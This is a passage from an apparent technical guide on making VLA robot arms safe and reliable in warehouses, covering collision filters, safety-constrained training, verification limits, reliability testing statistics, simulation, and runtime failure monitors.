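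*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added such a filter, called AEGIS, to π₀.₅ without retraining it. A vision-language model first identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. A second network finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and uses the distance between them as h.

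To test it, the team placed obstacles in 16 of the simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO, either next to the target or directly in the arm's path, and ran 1,600 trials:

| Movements allowed | Runs without a collision, π₀.₅ alone | With AEGIS | Tasks completed, π₀.₅ alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves but doesn't turn | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Gripper moves and turns | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

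Avoiding obstacles also helped the robot finish its tasks, because π₀.₅ alone often knocked things over and then couldn't reach the target. The exception was the longest tasks when the gripper could turn, where the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter. Hu and colleagues note that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as higher above the table, where the model may behave erratically. A site that adds a filter therefore has to test the model and the filter together.

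The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step. This almost certainly doesn't include the vision-language model that identifies the obstacle, because the whole control cycle lasts about 19 milliseconds.

Even with the filter, the arm hit something in almost a third of the runs in which the gripper could turn. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to perception errors, in which the software chose the wrong obstacle, located it badly, or underestimated its size. The filter protects only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit a shelf. The team also tried AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks, but the paper describes those results without giving success rates.

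The average also hides large differences between tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that in one group of tasks, AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. The paper's figures for AEGIS average out to exactly the values Hu and colleagues published, so they probably come from the same runs and don't confirm the result independently. The paper's own method applies constraints while the model generates its movement. It avoided collisions in 84% of runs in that group, compared with 75% for AEGIS, but took about 50% more steps.

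### Training the model to be safer

Developers can also make the model itself more cautious. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour and then trained the model to avoid it. In this kind of training, the policy earns a reward for completing tasks and incurs a cost for unsafe events. With J_R as the expected reward and J_C as the expected cost, the aim is to

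maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d,

where d is the permitted cost. Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% less cost from safety violations than the best earlier method, with a task success rate that was 3.85% higher.

This is a large improvement, but about a sixth of the cost remains. The constraint also limits only the average cost over many runs, not what the arm does on any particular pick. One violent collision with a cost of 100 counts the same as 100 light touches with a cost of 1 each. *ShieldVLA* (2026) makes a similar criticism and notes that such training often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method learns to estimate which situations are still safe, and switches from pursuing the task to recovering when the robot gets close to an unsafe one. Across five benchmarks, it reduced the cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. But this estimate of what is safe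 is learned, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar scenes.

SafeVLA and AEGIS used different tasks and measures, so their results can't establish whether training or filtering works better. A better-trained model should need fewer corrections from the filter, which would keep the arm more often in positions similar to those in its training data. But fine-tuning the model on a site's own goods may weaken the safe behaviour it learned in training without staff noticing, while the scanner and the speed limit stay the same.

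Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that training a model to be cautious can never be enough, because nothing then stops a wrong decision from reaching the motors. They propose two separate checks. A decision gate examines the plan and can reject it or ask the user a question. An action gate limits each movement, regardless of the plan. For the request "move the full cage to packing", the decision gate might question a destination near a fire exit, and the action gate would keep the robot's speed within its limit.

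Kim and colleagues support their argument with examples of possible failures, not experiments, so they don't prove that every future model will need such gates. A weaker version of the argument is enough for a warehouse that needs approval now, because a safety engineer can calculate the failure rate of a scanner and its brake circuit but has no accepted way to do so for a VLA.

The proposal has two practical problems. The first is that if each gate applies its own strict margin, the robot may hardly move. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that the decision gate approve a plan whenever the action gate can keep the required distance. The second is that the decision gate may itself be a foundation model, trained on much the same data as the model it checks. If a model overlooks an obstacle in 1 of 100 scenes and an independent check misses 1 in 100 of those, both miss the obstacle in only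 1 scene in 10,000. If the check misses half of them because both models have trouble with transparent film, the rate is 1 in 200. AEGIS has this weakness because its filter, though conventional, relies on learned models to find the obstacle.

### What engineers can prove

A proof about a robot always has conditions, which an assessor should read as carefully as the result. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right object and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the object and the gripper. But the software discards the farthest 20% of the measured points to remove errors. If those points belong to the handle of a pan, the ellipsoid may leave out part of the handle, and the proof would then no longer apply.

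Engineers can also prove that a robot arm will stop before it reaches a person. The software calculates every position that the arm and the person could reach before the arm stops, instead of using one fixed distance. It deliberately overestimates both regions, and the arm may continue if they don't overlap. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that such methods let an arm keep working with a person only about 0.2 metres away. Sensors must continuously measure the person's position and posture, and the proof doesn't cover cases where a sensor loses sight of the person's arm behind a shelf.

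Checking a planned route against rules such as "never enter aisle 7" can also prove that the robot will obey them, provided the site map is right and the robot follows the plan.

When a complete proof is too difficult, a runtime monitor can check the rule while the robot works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs ARIAC, a robotics competition set in a simulated warehouse with a floor robot, a ceiling-mounted robot and four automated vehicles. In *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC Competition*, Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues (2020) pointed out that scoring robots only on their tasks can be misleading, and added monitors based on safety standards. One monitor checked the distance between the ceiling robot and a person, according to the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). A robot that fills every order but passes too close to the person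 would score well in the competition and still fail this check.

The monitor checks only the runs it observes, so it doesn't prove that the next run will be safe. It also has to raise the alarm while the arm still has room to stop safely. If the arm needs 1.24 metres to stop, an alarm at 0.5 metres is too late.

Monitors can contain mistakes too. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to reduce this risk by generating monitors automatically. An engineer writes the rule in a restricted form of English, and software translates it into temporal logic and then into program code. This avoids mistakes in translating the rule by hand, but the engineer still has to write the right rule.

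A monitor is particularly useful alongside a proof because it can check whether the proof's conditions still hold. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a monitor that detects when a robot's surroundings no longer match the assumptions of an earlier proof. A cell with a filter like AEGIS could similarly slow the arm whenever the cameras measure a point outside the ellipsoid.

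Testing on the real machine is still necessary. The workshop report describes a robot arm for removing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm and checked them before and during operation. The monitors detected faults the team had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that the robot seemed to meet in simulation were a problem on the physical hardware.

### Why no proof covers a whole VLA

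To verify a neural network f, engineers have to show that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X,

where X is a set of possible inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For a small network that controls a motor, X might contain all speeds from 0 to 1.5 metres per second, and Y all braking commands above a certain strength. Testing can cover only some of the inputs, while a proof covers all of them.

The first difficulty is size. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the sign of a unit's input can change within X, an exact method may have to examine both cases, and 50 such units can produce up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Faster methods calculate only upper and lower bounds for each layer, but these bounds loosen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to prove a true statement.

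VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters in 2022. The tools had to handle only limited changes to given images. π₀ has about 24 times as many parameters, and its movements also depend on random noise, so a proof would have to cover every possible noise value or state a probability of failure.

The second difficulty is defining what X should contain, and faster computers would not remove it. An engineer would like to prove that the arm slows down for every image with a person in it. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula for which combinations show a person. X would have to include images of someone in a reflective vest, someone half hidden behind a pod, and a single gloved hand between two boxes. A second network could decide which images belong to X, but then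 the proof would depend on that network being right. Engineers could instead define X as all slightly altered versions of 1,000 known photographs, but the proof would not cover a worker who looks different from the people in them.

The arm's movement also changes the next image, so a proof about a whole pick would need an accurate description of how goods slide, bend and fall.

Engineers have verified learned components in narrower settings. In one example from the workshop report, a team verified the networks that interpret sonar images for an underwater pipe-following robot, along with some aspects of the complete system. For VLAs, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists certified robustness over a robot's whole movement as an open problem. If a supplier claims a VLA is verified, the buyer should ask exactly which inputs and which property the proof covers.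 The proof may cover only a filter around the model, which can still be useful because distances and speeds are easy to define.

### What the limits miss

An arm can pick the wrong item while staying within every limit on speed, force and workspace. A check on separation distance gives the same result whether the gripper holds the phone case the customer ordered or someone else's medicine, so the cell still needs its barcode scan.

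The limits also don't cover items that the robot drops. An item that falls 2 metres hits the floor at over 6 metres per second, and a bottle may then roll well beyond the protective zone. The protective stop can itself cause the drop. An arm that brakes from 1.5 metres per second in 0.3 seconds pulls on a 2.27 kg item, the heaviest that Vulcan Pick handles, with an extra force of about 11 newtons. If the suction cup can hold the item's weight but not this extra force, the item comes loose just as someone approaches. Engineers should therefore test emergency braking with the heaviest and the smoothest items, and check that the gripper still holds the item when the power fails.

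Sensors also have blind spots. A scanner that scans horizontally at ankle height detects a person's legs but may miss a ladder or a load that sticks out above it. Depth cameras often give no valid reading at edges and on reflective surfaces, such as the shiny packaging common in warehouses. Bajrami and colleagues' software had to work around this problem. Neither a barrier function nor a fallback controller can avoid an obstacle that isn't in its data.

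Stopping can also be dangerous. Kim and colleagues give the example of a household robot that freezes while holding a hot pan because a child has come near. They suggest that it should instead keep a larger distance, such as 1 metre rather than 0.3, and put the pan down further away. In a warehouse, an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a shelf may keep the hand trapped, and a humanoid that loses power mid-step may fall on the person it stopped for. The risk assessment therefore has to cover what the robot should do with its load after each kind of stop, and how a worker can push the arm away without waiting for a technician.

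## Measuring reliability before the robot goes live

A site has to test how often the arm picks the right item, because limits on the arm's movement don't ensure that it will. The site must first define a successful pick. A useful definition is that the ordered item ends up undamaged in the right tote within a set time. If testers only check whether something reached the tote, they will count a wrong phone case as a success.

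### What to measure

A success rate means little without the cell's speed. At 300 picks an hour, a success rate of 80% means 60 failures an hour, 99% means three an hour, and 99.9% means about one every 3.3 hours. Nomagic says no company's VLAs reach 99.9% on their own at customers' sites.

Units per hour should include the time the arm spends waiting for help. Suppose it makes 300 picks an hour while running, but stops after every 20 minutes of work and waits five minutes for someone to free it. It works for 20 of every 25 minutes, so its real output is 240 picks an hour. The time between interventions also shows whether one person could look after several cells or would have to stay beside this one.

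Failures differ in severity, so a cell with a lower failure rate can still lose more time. At 300 picks an hour, a cell that fails on 1% of picks but recovers by itself in ten seconds loses 30 seconds an hour on average, while one that fails on 0.1% but jams for ten minutes each time loses three minutes. The test record should therefore separate failures that the robot corrects, failures that need a person, wrong items that nobody notices, damaged goods, and events that could have hurt someone.

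### The PhAIL test

Few published tests of VLAs measure all this. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 papers on real robots and found that most ran each task only 10 to 20 times. None gave a confidence interval, the range of true success rates consistent with the result.

Arkhangelskiy's own test is closer to warehouse work. A Franka arm with a two-finger gripper moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries one by one from one bin to another. Four policies controlled it in turn: π₀.₅, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, SmolVLA (a small model from Hugging Face) and ACT, which is not strictly a VLA. All four were fine-tuned on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours in total, using their developers' standard settings or close to them.

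The results cover about 995 runs, or episodes. In 396 of them, a person controlled the same arm remotely to provide a human reference. Software chose at random which policy would run next, and the operator didn't know which one it was, so they couldn't help a favourite by, for example, arranging its items more neatly. The operator could intervene only by triggering a safety stop.

For each item, the analysis records the time T since the previous successful placement. Plotting the share of items completed by each time t gives the curve

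F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

If an item falls out of the work area, or the operator has to stop the arm for safety, the analysis sets T to infinity. The curve then levels off, and the gap below 100% is the share of unrecoverable failures. If the arm is still working on an item when time runs out, the analysis records only that the item took longer than the time observed, because the arm might have finished it later.

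The average time per item, with a limit τ, is

∫₀^τ (1 − F(t)) dt.

PhAIL sets τ to 240 seconds, so a lost item counts as 240 seconds. Suppose eight of ten items take 20 seconds each, one takes 60, and one falls on the floor. The success rate within 30 seconds is 80%, and the completed items took 24 seconds on average. Including the lost item raises the average to 46 seconds.

| Controller | Average time per item | Speed relative to the human reference | Items lost outside the work area | Runs ended by a safety stop |
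|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | – | – |
| π₀.₅ | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 5.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 4.9% | 12.2% |

The best policies were about seven times slower than the human reference. The safety-stop figures are less certain, because another table in the paper gives them as 4.2%, 4.2%, 2.0% and 18.6%. In both tables, SmolVLA needed by far the most stops. ACT needed the fewest but lost the most items, so a single failure rate would have hidden the difference in how they fail.

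The winner also depends on the measure. GR00T completed the most items within 30 seconds and had the lowest average time. π₀.₅ was best on relative speed when each object counted equally. ACT was the most likely to beat the human's time on an item, because its times varied widely, from very quick to very slow. A site should therefore choose its main measure before the test. Otherwise, a supplier can pick the one on which its model does best.

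### Seven times slower, or 5% of human speed?

Positronic Robotics, the company Arkhangelskiy founded, has published a figure that looks much worse. A summary of his talk, Positronic Robotics' *The VLA Reality Check*, gives results from April 2026 in which the best model reached 5% of human throughput and needed help about every four minutes. The underlying numbers are in the launch post, Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL*, and they show that the two comparisons use different people:

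| Comparison for π₀.₅ | Robot | Person | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per hour, against bare hands | 64 | 1,331 | 5% |
| Items per hour, against remote control | 64 | 330 | 19% |
| Average time per item, against remote control | 77.7 s | 10.5 s | 14% |

Most of the gap between 5% and 14% comes from the remote control, which makes a person four times slower. The last two rows differ at least partly because the average time counts a lost item as 240 seconds. An operator deciding whether to replace a manual station needs the comparison with bare hands. A developer comparing policies learns more from the comparison with remote control, because the person and the policy then use the same arm and gripper.

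The figure of four minutes between assists calls for more caution because it depends on the test's time limit. A typical run had eight items and allowed 30 seconds for each, or four minutes in total, and most of the policies' runs ended because time ran out. Arkhangelskiy shows that the measured time between failures rises when the limit is longer. The figure is therefore enough to show that these models can't work unattended, but not to estimate how often someone would have to help on a full shift.

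The research institute Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and argues that a 20-hour working day can make up for it. Those hours would not be enough for π₀.₅. At 64 items an hour, it would move 1,280 items in 20 hours, slightly fewer than a person moves by hand in one hour.

PhAIL's author, Positronic Robotics, has a commercial interest in the subject. According to *Is Physical AI Ready?* (2026), the company sells tools for turning AI models into working robot behaviours, and its partners in the benchmark sell cloud computing and data services. Poor results from standard models could help sell such tools. However, none of the four policies is Positronic's own, and the company publishes video and robot data from every run, so others can check the scores.

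The test was also limited because it used a research arm with a gripper rather than a suction cup, nobody tuned the training for each model, and all four objects appeared in the training data. Positronic reports a strong link between the hours of demonstrations for an object and the models' speed with it. With only four objects, though, the link may exist because some objects are easier to pick up than others, such as spoons compared with scissors.

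PhAIL tested GR00T N1.6, not its successor N1.7, so newer models may do better. But results from other real robots also fall well short of warehouse reliability. Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) reports that the best model in RoboChallenge, a benchmark of 30 everyday tasks, succeeded 50.33% of the time in January 2026. In September, the robot maker Figure claimed a 56% success rate on household tasks in unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

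### How many picks a claim needs

Suppose a supplier claims at least 99.9% success and the site wants 95% confidence in that claim. If the true rate were only 99.9%, the probability of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The site needs enough picks to bring this down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, so 2,995 picks.

At 300 picks an hour, this takes about ten hours. Any failure means a longer test:

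| Success rate to show | Picks needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 47,400 | About 63,000 |

If a robot makes 20 picks without a failure, as in a typical demonstration, the result shows only that its true success rate is probably at least 86%. Results that include failures are uncertain too. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 70 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be between 80.5% and 95.9%. After 1,030 runs, the range narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

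A good robot can also fail the zero-failure test by bad luck. One that fails once in 2,000 picks fails half as often as the requirement allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 picks without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A supplier therefore has a strong incentive to repeat the test until the robot passes. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The site's managers should see the record of every attempt.

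### Similar picks and changing stock

The formula assumes that picks are independent, but picks from the same bin share the lighting, the camera position and often the arrangement of the items. In PhAIL, times within a run were so similar that Arkhangelskiy's analysis counts 2.25 placements as about one independent placement. If failures in a warehouse test were correlated to the same degree, the site would need about 6,740 picks instead of 2,995.

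Repeated picks of the same product may add little evidence of reliability. Suppose a robot picks each of 300 products ten times without a failure. If it always succeeds or always fails with a given product, the 3,000 picks contain only 300 independent results, which support a success rate of at least 99.0%. Testing 3,000 different products once each would be better, provided they represent what customers order.

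Even a well-chosen sample represents only the stock at the time. Suppose a new product in clear film later makes up 5% of picks and the robot fails on 10% of them. Those failures alone would amount to 0.5% of all picks, five times the total that 99.9% reliability allows. The site can reduce this risk by testing groups of products separately, but showing 99.9% reliability for each of 20 groups takes 59,900 picks, or about 200 hours. It makes more sense to test common and difficult groups thoroughly and have people pick new kinds of product until the site has tested them.

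Any change to the equipment can invalidate earlier results. In PhAIL, the camera and the destination bin were sometimes on opposite sides of the work area, so the other bin partly blocked the view. GR00T completed 57.8% of items with a clear view and 35.6% with a partly blocked one. For π₀.₅, the difference was only about six percentage points.

The software around the model also affects reliability. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten after researchers modified it. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The model was the same, so a reliability figure applies to the whole robot cell, including its cameras, gripper and control software.

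Some faults appear only as a robot ages. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. A ten-hour test of a new machine would almost certainly have missed this fault, however many picks it included.

### Comparing two models

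A site often has to decide whether a new model is better than the current one. If it tests the old model on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, it may mostly measure differences in lighting or stock. PhAIL avoids this by switching between models at random on the same equipment.

Paired testing goes further by giving both models the same starting scene, for example by repacking the bin from a photograph. Scenes in which both succeed or both fail don't help to decide between them. If only the new model succeeds in b scenes and only the old one in c, the test statistic is

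(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose the new model succeeds in 970 of 1,000 scenes and the old one in 950. Only the new model succeeds in 30 scenes, and only the old one in 10. The result is 20² / 40 = 10. Without the pairing, the same totals would give only 5.2, because the difficulty of the scenes adds random variation.

Arkhangelskiy states that reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points between two models takes 600 to 1,500 paired runs per object, but the formula in the paper gives about 310 to 780 pairs. The figures agree if the first range counts each model's runs separately, so a site planning such a test should check whether a quoted number means pairs or runs.

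Comparing the whole time curves can require far fewer runs. Arkhangelskiy measures the largest vertical gap between two models' curves for each object and averages it over the four objects. With 25 to 30 runs per object and model, this could usually distinguish ACT from GR00T and π₀.₅, but those two were too similar to tell apart. The method can show that two curves differ but not which model is better, and it can't replace the 2,995 picks when a contract requires 99.9% success.

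A sequential test lets the site stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, using a rule written before the first pick. Simply checking the results every hour and stopping when they look good would raise the chance of approving a bad robot. One standard rule compares two failure rates, such as an unacceptable p₁ = 0.1% and a comfortable p₀ = 0.02%. After n picks with k failures, it calculates how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀:

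L = (p₁ / p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

To keep the risks of rejecting a good robot and accepting a bad one at about 5% each, the site rejects the robot once L reaches 19 and accepts it once L falls to 1/19. With these rates, it rejects after two failures in the first 344 picks or three in the first 2,356. A robot that fails on 1% of picks would usually be rejected in little more than an hour. A robot with no failures is accepted after 3,679 picks, somewhat more than the simple test requires, but a robot with the comfortable failure rate passes about 95% of the time, compared with 55% in the simple test.

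### When conventional software checks the VLA

Many cells combine a VLA with conventional software that catches its mistakes. If the VLA fails on 5% of picks and the software catches 98% of those failures, the share that gets through is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

At 300 picks an hour, the VLA still fails 15 times, so this is not the same as 99.9% success. The software catches 14.7 of these failures, and if it can only call a person, someone has to help about every four minutes. If it can complete 90% of the caught picks itself, about 1.5 an hour are left for a person. False alarms that stopped 2% of the good picks would add 5.7 calls an hour.

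The 98% also has to come from the VLA's own failures. A supplier might instead measure it by deliberately dropping ordinary boxes, which the cameras can see well. Suppose one pick in ten involves clear film, which confuses both the VLA and the checking software:

| Goods | Picks | VLA failures | Share caught | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film | 100 | 30 | 60% | 12 |
| Everything else | 900 | 20 | 98% | 0.4 |
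| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 75% | 12.4 |

The VLA still fails on 5% of picks, and the software still catches 98% of failures with ordinary goods. But 1.24% of all picks now fail unnoticed, about 12 times the first estimate. At 300 picks an hour, that is an unnoticed failure about every 16 minutes instead of every 3.3 hours.

Testing the VLA separately from the software that catches its failures doesn't reduce the number of picks much either. To show with 95% confidence that the software catches at least 98% of failures, testers need to see it catch 149 in a row. A VLA that fails 5% of the time needs about 2,980 picks to produce that many failures, almost as many as it takes to show that the complete cell is 99.9% reliable. Provoking failures with difficult goods is quicker, but the result applies only to those goods.

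### Why testing can't establish a safety function

A safety function at performance level d may have no more than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence and no failures, would take

−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours,

or 342 years for a single robot running continuously. For comparison, Figure's ten-month pilot at a BMW factory added up to about 1,250 operating hours, so a supplier would need 2,400 such pilots. The fleet of 500 robots in the earlier example, with its 2.5 million hours a year, would get there in 14 months, but workers would be relying on an unproven function all that time. A change to the function could also mean starting again.

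Even those hours would prove little unless someone regularly checked the function, because a broken scanner can go unnoticed until a person steps in front of the robot. Safety engineers therefore rely on known component failure rates, duplicate circuits, automatic self-tests and controlled software development. They still test the function, for example by placing a test object in the scanner's field, but only to confirm that the design works as intended.

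### Simulation as a test bed

Simulation can supply many test runs cheaply. According to Epoch AI, the Toyota Research Institute used about 1,800 real runs and 47,000 simulated ones to evaluate its robot policies in 2025. However, it is hard to know how well simulated results predict performance in the real cell.

NVIDIA points out that developers often train and test a model in the same simulated surroundings, so a high score may only show that the model has memorised them. LIBERO-Plus found that success rates fell when the scene was changed, which supports this. Software can reconstruct a realistic scene from photographs of the actual site, but NVIDIA says preparing one can take over an hour. That is reasonable for one picking station but not for thousands of different bins.

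Wrong assumptions in a simulation can matter as much as unrealistic images. *Understanding Robots* describes how Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse-picking robot in a simulation that assumed people always went to the nearest robot. Real people didn't always do this, and the small difference had a huge effect on performance. Running the same simulation more times would not have revealed the mistake.

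General simulated benchmarks are a poor guide to how a model will perform in a particular robot cell. NVIDIA's RoboLab consists largely of picking and placing objects, and π₀.₅ was for a time one of the two best policies on it, according to itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* In NVIDIA's results, GR00T N1.6 succeeded in only 7.2% of 1,200 runs. In PhAIL, which uses a real arm, the two models were statistically indistinguishable, and each completed nearly half the items. This doesn't prove that RoboLab is wrong, because the tasks differ and PhAIL fine-tuned both models for its own. But a buyer who had used RoboLab to choose between them would have expected a large difference that didn't appear in PhAIL.

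The choice of tasks can also decide a ranking. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks. It did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. A few more precision tasks could have put another model first. In a different simulated benchmark, from November 2026, all nine language models earned full marks for moving around a warehouse, according to Laurente-Ticong. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and grasping was a persistent problem. A warehouse that needs picking should look at the grasping scores instead of the average.

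A simulation of the site's own cell is more useful if the site compares its results with those from the real cell. Suppose three versions of a model score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation and 60%, 50% and 40% on the real arm. The simulation ranks them in the right order, so it can help a developer choose which version to test next. It would still be dangerous to approve the best version because it scored 90% in simulation, when it scores only 60% on the real arm.

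The site can correct such errors by running some scenes both in simulation and on the real arm. Suppose the model succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated scenes. In 200 scenes that the site also runs on the real arm, the model succeeds 91% of the time in simulation and 86% in reality. Subtracting this five-point difference from 92% gives an estimate of 87% for the real cell. If the two results disagree in 18 of the 200 scenes, the margin of error is about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the 200 real runs alone, so the 10,000 simulated runs add very little precision. The simulation would have to agree with reality far more often to replace many real picks.

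### Learned world models

A world model can replace a programmed simulator, so nobody has to build a three-dimensional model of every product. The policy receives a starting image and outputs a movement, and the world model generates the images that would follow. The policy then responds to those images, and the cycle repeats until the pick ends.

But the result depends on how accurate the predictions are. Each generated image becomes the input for the next, so a small error early in a pick can grow. Contact is especially hard to predict because a suction cup's grip may depend on a tiny leak that the camera can't see. If the training data contain mostly successful picks, the world model may show the book rising with the cup when the real one would stay in the bin. A world model trained on the same recordings as the policy may also miss the same things the policy misses, much as the checking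 software did with clear film.

A world model can have high overall accuracy and still miss every failure. If a policy succeeds on 95% of real picks, a world model that always predicts success is right 95% of the time but predicts none of the failures. A supplier who offers a world model as a test bed should therefore show how many real failures the model predicted, how many of its predicted failures didn't happen, and whether both figures hold for products that were not in its training data.

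## Supervising the robot in operation and approving model updates

After launch, the earlier test results gradually go out of date as new products arrive, cameras get knocked, and the supplier sends new versions of the model. Watching every pick might take a person as much time as doing the picking, but a runtime monitor, a program that watches a policy while it acts and raises an alarm or stops it, can do most of the watching.

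None of the monitors described here is safety-rated, so they may reduce jams, damage and wrong picks but can't replace the scanner.

### What a monitor can watch

Some monitors read the model's internal activations, the numbers its network calculates between the camera image and the movement. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that turns a VLA's activations into a failure score in under a millisecond. Engineers train it on successful and failed runs, then use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from the successful runs. As with the robots that ask for help, conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't extend to new kinds of task.

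A new cell has few recorded failures to train on. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need only successful demonstrations. In a demonstration that lasts T seconds, the share of the task remaining at time t is 1 − t/T. A linear formula learns to estimate this share from the activations of π₀.₅. When the robot is working, the monitor calculates

estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

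where μ is the average length of a successful run, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. At 300 picks an hour, a pick takes 12 seconds, so 25% should remain after nine. If the estimate is still 60% because the arm hasn't gripped the book, the robot is 35 percentage points behind. But an arm that smoothly picks the wrong book may be exactly on schedule, and this monitor could miss it.

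*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for that kind of mistake by measuring which parts of the image most influence the robot's next movement. The software calculates how much of this influence comes from the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the gripper and everything else. It compares the pattern with one from a recorded successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ too much for three seconds. The monitor needs an outline of every object and a recording of a successful run of a similar task.

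A check can also run before the arm moves. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to score each proposed action chunk. If the score is too low, the VLA generates another chunk, up to a limit of five. If they all fail, the system carries out the one with the highest score, but in a warehouse the arm should stop instead. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector for failures that are already visible with a network that predicts the risk from the proposed action.

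When a supplier gives no access to the policy's internals, a separate vision-language model can monitor the camera images. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, which classified each moment in recordings from mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

| Monitor | Tested on | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of warning | Unseen tasks |
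|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, two versions, as tested by Bhardwaj and colleagues | π₀.₅ in the VLABench simulator | 72% and 77% | 5% | After 53% and 75% of the run | Slightly worse |
| Progress probe, Bhardwaj and colleagues | The same | 64% | 5% | After 60% of the run | Almost unchanged |
| Attention, Darwish and colleagues | Four VLAs in the LIBERO simulator | 87% to 100% | 3% to 5% | After 5 to 12 of 20 seconds | Needs a similar successful run |
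| Action check, Sun and colleagues | RynnVLA-002 in LIBERO | 98% of bad chunks | 4.9% of good chunks | Before the movement | Not reported |
| Vision-language model, Farooq and colleagues | Recordings of mobile robots | Up to 98% of unsafe events, but at most 22% at a useful time | Not given per event | Mostly too early | No training on the task |

In *SAFE*'s own tests, the probability that a failed run scored higher than a successful one averaged 0.81 to 0.82 on familiar simulated tasks and 0.77 to 0.78 on unseen ones. Both activation monitors were also among the best in tests with real Franka arms, but the evidence is limited. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 for distinguishing failed from normal moments in six real tasks, but their six individual results average 0.72. For pouring coffee beans, the monitor scored 0.26, worse than chance, but 0.84 when it had not been trained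 on that task. At least one of these numbers is probably a mistake.

The attention monitor has the best detection rates, but they were measured only in simulation, and some are based on few cases. It caught all 11 failures of π₀.₅, which is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 76%. It ignores the first two seconds and then waits for three seconds of deviation, so it can't stop a 12-second pick in the first five seconds. In most of the failures it failed to detect, the model attended to the right object but the arm physically missed it.

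Checking actions in advance raised average success from 30.8% to 37.6% across four sets of tasks, and from 86.5% to 90.7% on six tasks the original model already did well. It also increased computing time per step from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. The labels for good and bad chunks came largely from another network's estimates, so the 98% partly measures agreement between two networks.

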